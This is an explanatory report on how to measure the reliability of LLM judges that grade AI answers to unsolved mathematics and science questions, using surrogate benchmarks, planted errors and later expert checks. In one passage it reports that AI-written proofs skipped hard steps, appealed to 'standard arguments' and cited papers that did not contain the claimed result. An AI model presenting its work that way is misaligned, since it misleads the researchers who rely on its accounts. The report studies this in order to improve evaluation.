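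The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist items. It accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and would have been 0.523 for a perfect judge's, so the 0.52 was not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, the same 4.7% error rate gave values from 0.01, when all the answers were about equally complete, to 0.68, when they varied widely. A judge that was wrong on 20% of items could score as high as one wrong on 10% if the answers it judged were more varied. Repeated mistakes can also raise KR-20. Haiku's errors clustered within questions and answers, which gave a KR-20 of 0.52, compared with about 0.47 if errors had occurred at the same rates but at random.

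Two statistics that can be mistaken for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions had similar problems. With pass marks from four to seven claims, the judge made the right decision on 90% to 96% of answers. The dependability index, which depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark, was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and 0.54 to 0.68 for a perfect judge. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a decision would stay the same with different checklist items, was only 0.75 to 0.85 for the perfect judge.

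Zhu recommends choosing the statistic to fit the question:

| Question | What answers it | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| How often is a pass or fail decision right? | Comparison with correct decisions | Yes |
| Which kinds of mistake does the judge make? | Its a and f, for each checklist item | Yes |
| Does the wording of the prompt change its verdicts? | Verdicts under several wordings | No |
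| Do the checklist items rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | No |

Inconsistency is more informative than consistency because it proves that some verdicts are wrong. If two judges disagree on 20% of answers, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. The same reasoning applies when one judge grades the same answer repeatedly. In the audit of AI-written research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 52 submissions four times each and changed its grade at least once on 22 of them. If each submission deserved a single grade, at least 22 of its 208 grades were wrong, or about 11%. GPT-6 Astra changed its grade on seven submissions, so its minimum is about 3%. Any number of the unchanged grades could also be wrong.

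## Do results from questions with known answers carry over to questions without them?

A judge's results on questions with known answers are a poor guide to its reliability on open ones. One judge had a precision of 31% on HLE but only about 11% on unsolved questions, as far as people have been able to check. Other judges' precision on open problems has ranged from 6.5% to 100%, depending on the judge, the problems and what counts as correct. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics.

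### Testing a judge on surrogate questions

Researchers can't score a judge's verdicts on questions without known answers, so they test the judge on surrogate questions that have them. They hide the answer key from the judge, then compare its verdicts with the key to estimate a and f. They then assume that the judge has the same a and f on the open questions.

Nie and colleagues used HLE, which has known answers, as a surrogate for UQ, their set of 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They chose HLE because its questions are similarly hard and varied. To build UQ, they started with about three million unanswered questions on 80 sites and kept those that were at least two years old, had enough views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models and then people removed questions that were vague, easy or subjective.

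Even if a and f carry over, precision changes with the share of answers that are correct. On HLE, where that share was 13%, UQ's main judge, the three-stage o3 pipeline, had an a of 34%, an f of about 11% and a precision of 31%. If only 1% of the answers to unsolved questions are correct, the same a and f give a precision of 3%.

The two rates can also change, for several reasons:

- **Difficulty.** Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject more correct answers as questions get harder. Open questions are often harder than any surrogate, although some stay open only because few people have tried them.
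- **Subject and form.** HLE asks for short final answers, while many UQ questions ask for a proof. Mathematics and computer science sites supplied 361 of the 500 UQ questions, and the physics, chemistry and biology sites only 11, so UQ itself says little about judging science.
- **The answering model.** An f measured on an older model's answers may be too low for a newer model's.
- **Training data.** HLE's questions are public, and a judge that has memorised the answers is really doing answer matching. Its results on HLE will then look better than its results on open questions.

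Researchers can avoid the last problem by using answers that nobody has published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems from mathematicians who had solved them but never put the proofs online. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system beforehand, except through a service that kept no data. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 mathematicians refereed them without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without a further check. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

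The project tested models on solving problems rather than judging solutions, but its solutions and referee reports would make a good test for a judge. However, it has only ten problems, and newer models may have trained on them because the organisers published everything in June 2026.

### A transfer test with 30 questions

Nie and colleagues checked whether results on HLE carry over by running the same judges, with the same prompts, on 30 Stack Exchange questions. These questions had known answers, such as ones the asker had accepted, but otherwise met UQ's criteria. They report that the judges' accuracies were close to those on HLE, as were the gaps between how well each model judged and how well it answered.

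Thirty questions are too few to show that the judge's rates of accepting right answers (a) and wrong answers (f) carry over to questions without known answers. Suppose a model gets four of the 30 right, and the judge accepts two of those four answers and three of the 26 wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval is then 7% to 93% for a and 2% to 30% for f. Having several models answer the same 30 questions produces more verdicts, but they still cover only 30 questions.

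The most important limitation is that people had already answered the 30 questions, so they don't test judges on questions nobody has answered. The answers may also have been in the judges' training data. An accepted answer on Stack Exchange is a weaker label than an expert's key, since it mainly shows that the asker was satisfied.

### What people found on the unsolved questions

In the real test, eight models answered all 500 UQ questions and the o3 pipeline judged the answers. It accepted 193 answers to 144 questions. Experts and some of the people who had asked the questions checked answers to 91 of the 144 and found correct answers to ten. Six were in mathematics and only one was in physics.

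Ten out of 91 is 11%. The pipeline's rate on HLE was 31%, or 40% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to accept each answer.

The 11% is probably too low, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the checked answers lean towards wrong ones. The figure for all 144 questions could range from 7%, if none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them did. It would reach 31% only if about two thirds of the unchecked questions had a correct answer, which seems unlikely.

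| Answering model | Answers accepted, out of 500 | Correct, out of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15.0%) | 4 of 46 |
| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5.0%) | 3 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5.0%) | 2 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 (2.2%) | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 (1.4%) | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 (1.2%) | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | – |

The acceptance rates in the table show that the judge was much stricter on UQ than on HLE, with a lower f. At its HLE f of 11%, it should accept about 11% of the answers from a model that is always wrong, and more from a model that is sometimes right. On UQ it accepted less than 11% of the answers from seven of the eight models, and the average was 4.8%. Its precision still fell to 11% because correct answers were so rare. That precision doesn't by itself show that a or f changed, since the HLE rates would produce the same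 figure if about 4% of the answers were correct.

The false acceptance rate, f, also varied greatly between answering models. If the checked answers are typical, about 68 of o3-pro's 75 accepted answers were wrong, which gives an f of about 14%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, f can't have been much above 1%, so no single value measured on HLE could have been right for both models. The judge may have accepted a larger share of o3-pro's wrong answers because it was built on o3, a close relative that may make the same mistakes, or because o3-pro's wrong answers are more convincing.

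There is almost no evidence about a, because people mostly checked only accepted answers. In one small exception, reviewers checked all 100 answers that four models gave to 25 questions. They found one correct answer among the three the judge had accepted and none among the 97 it had rejected, which is too few correct answers to estimate a.

Checking has since fallen behind. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's leaderboard, still listed ten solved questions in June 2026. GPT-5 had the highest acceptance rate, with 88 of 500 answers accepted, but no confirmed solutions. Until someone checks those 88, it is unclear whether GPT-5 solves more problems than o3-pro or gets more wrong answers past the judge.

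### Planting errors in correct solutions

Researchers can also make their own labels by inserting a mistake into a correct solution, then checking whether the judge detects it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of software security, uses this method because no labels exist for the errors in its models' reasoning.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) applies the method to mathematics. The researchers started with reference solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and matched each part of a proof to the marks it earns. They then inserted subtle errors that should lose a specific number of marks, producing 48 faulty or partly faulty solutions with human-verified grades. A judge can grade these with the reference solution and marking scheme, or with only the problem and the candidate's proof. Comparing its accuracy in the two cases can show how much the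 key helps.

A test of this kind also needs unedited solutions, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) included them when it tested whether six models could detect omissions, contradictions and invented details planted in reasoning about images. The models' detection rates depended on how the researchers asked, so a detection rate reflects the prompt as well as the model.

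Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because they often clash with the rest of the solution. In a correct solution to the gas problem, the gas exchanges no heat and does no work, so its temperature stays at 300 K. If someone changes the last line to 270 K, a judge only has to notice that it contradicts the line before. The model's own wrong solution, which ends at 189 K, has no such contradiction because the mistake comes early and the later steps follow from it.

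Many natural errors don't involve a false calculation. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied solutions written as chains of arithmetic, 67.1% of the failed solutions contained no false equation. A detector that relied on the equations flagged solutions with a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct ones. A probe that used altered versions of the questions exposed 81.4% of the failures caused by a wrong plan or a misread question, though only 71% of the questions allowed a valid alteration. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) likewise notes that checking individual steps can't establish whether a solution addresses the right problem or starts from valid premises.

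Natural errors in proofs also tend to occur in the hardest steps. The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues often found that AI solutions explained routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the most difficult steps. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Planting errors by changing a sign or a number doesn't test whether a judge notices these problems.

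The share of errors a judge catches also depends on the mix of errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested a judge on models' natural mistakes in setting up optimisation problems. The judge caught 95% of the mistakes in defining variables but only 72% of those in parameters. It would therefore catch about 90% of the errors in a test where four fifths concerned variables and the rest parameters, but about 77% if those proportions were reversed.

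Unlike surrogate questions, planted errors can test a judge on the open questions themselves. When a judge accepts a derivation, a researcher can introduce an error into an essential step and ask the judge to evaluate it again. The edited derivation is invalid whether or not the original was sound, so accepting it is a mistake. This measures how often the judge misses planted errors on those questions, but it could miss natural errors much more often.

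### Scoring verdicts once the truth is known

When experts settle an open problem or check a proposed solution, they show whether a judge's earlier verdict was right. Two projects from 2026 provide enough detail to estimate a judge's precision this way.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent with a built-in judge, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. Mathematicians then graded the responses that the judge had accepted.

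An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, asked experts for 18 research projects with no known solution. Their system uses separate agents to write and judge proofs. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, it assessed 214 candidate proofs, and experts reviewed every proof it accepted.

| Judge and problems | Accepted | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 pipeline, UQ | Answers to 144 questions | 91 questions | 10 (11%) |
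| Aletheia, Erdős problems, as written | 212 answers | 200 | 63 (31.5%) |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems, as intended | 212 answers | 200 | 13 (6.5%) |
| QED with GPT-5.5, research projects | 17 proofs | 17 | 17 (100%) |

Aletheia has two figures because 50 of its solutions were valid but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. In some cases the database or Erdős himself had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had misread a technical term because it didn't have the site's definitions. The 31.5% counts these solutions as correct, which is fairer to the judge, but the 6.5% matters more to someone who wants the problem solved. The judge was lenient by either standard, accepting 137 flawed answers. At most 637 of the 700 responses could have been flawed, so its f was at least 21%.

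Eight of the 13 meaningful solutions were already in the literature. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős Problem 397 appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. A judge's training data may therefore have included the answer to a supposedly open question.

QED's result is the best of the three, but it rests on few problems. An and colleagues describe it as a false positive rate of zero out of 17. In this report's terms, that is a precision of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 80%, but the 17 accepted proofs came from a handful of projects, so they are not independent tests. If nearly all of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, f was probably below 2%, but experts did not systematically review those proofs.

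The design of QED's judge may explain part of its success. The judge compares what the proof establishes with the original problem word by word, looks up every citation, and requires full detail for the steps the proof marks as new and difficult. These checks address common faults in natural proofs. The experts had also written most of the problems during their own research, so misstated problems were less likely than in an old database.

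Larger projects have produced more solutions than experts can check. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, ran their system on about 3,800 open problems in mathematics and computer science. It flagged 485 results as promising, and the researchers estimate that 214 of them solved the problem. Language models helped to produce most of that estimate, so it isn't an independent test of the judge. For problems from one leading conference, the researchers counted only solutions that the original papers' authors had confirmed, which left four of the 41 promising results. In the other collections, they estimated that 47% of the promising results were solutions. The conference problems may have been harder, but the stricter standard must account for some of the difference.

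*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) shows why a model's review of its own work is a weak substitute for an answer key. A model made three passes over 200 conjectures and produced purported proofs or disproofs of 125, which a fresh copy of the same model then reviewed. The copy approved 80% to 85% of those from the first two passes and all 17 from the third. The third pass covered conjectures the model had twice failed to settle, so one would expect more mistakes and a lower approval rate. With only 17 results, though, the perfect rate could be luck.

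OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-generated math papers could provide a much larger test. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers covered 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. More may be faulty, because careful checking takes much longer than a day. Researchers could record judges' verdicts on the remaining papers now and score those verdicts as mathematicians confirm or refute the results.

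Machine-checked proofs settle some problems without a human referee. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires models to prove or disprove, in the proof checker Lean, 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Researchers could test a judge this way by asking it to assess an ordinary written proof and then trying to translate the proof into Lean.

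Such a test would measure a better than f, because a successful translation shows that the proof was essentially right, but a failed one doesn't show that it was wrong. The translator may have lacked the skill or the necessary background results. The human checks on UQ had the opposite bias, towards wrong answers. Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so it would not have caught Aletheia's 50 valid solutions to unintended problems.

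In the natural sciences, an experiment can show whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a judge accepts a derivation of the temperature at which a new material becomes superconducting, and a laboratory later measures that temperature. A close match supports the verdict, although a flawed derivation can still give the right number. Nobody appears to have published a test of judges on such predictions. Researchers who try one should save the verdicts before the measurement becomes public, because a judge trained after that may have learned the result.
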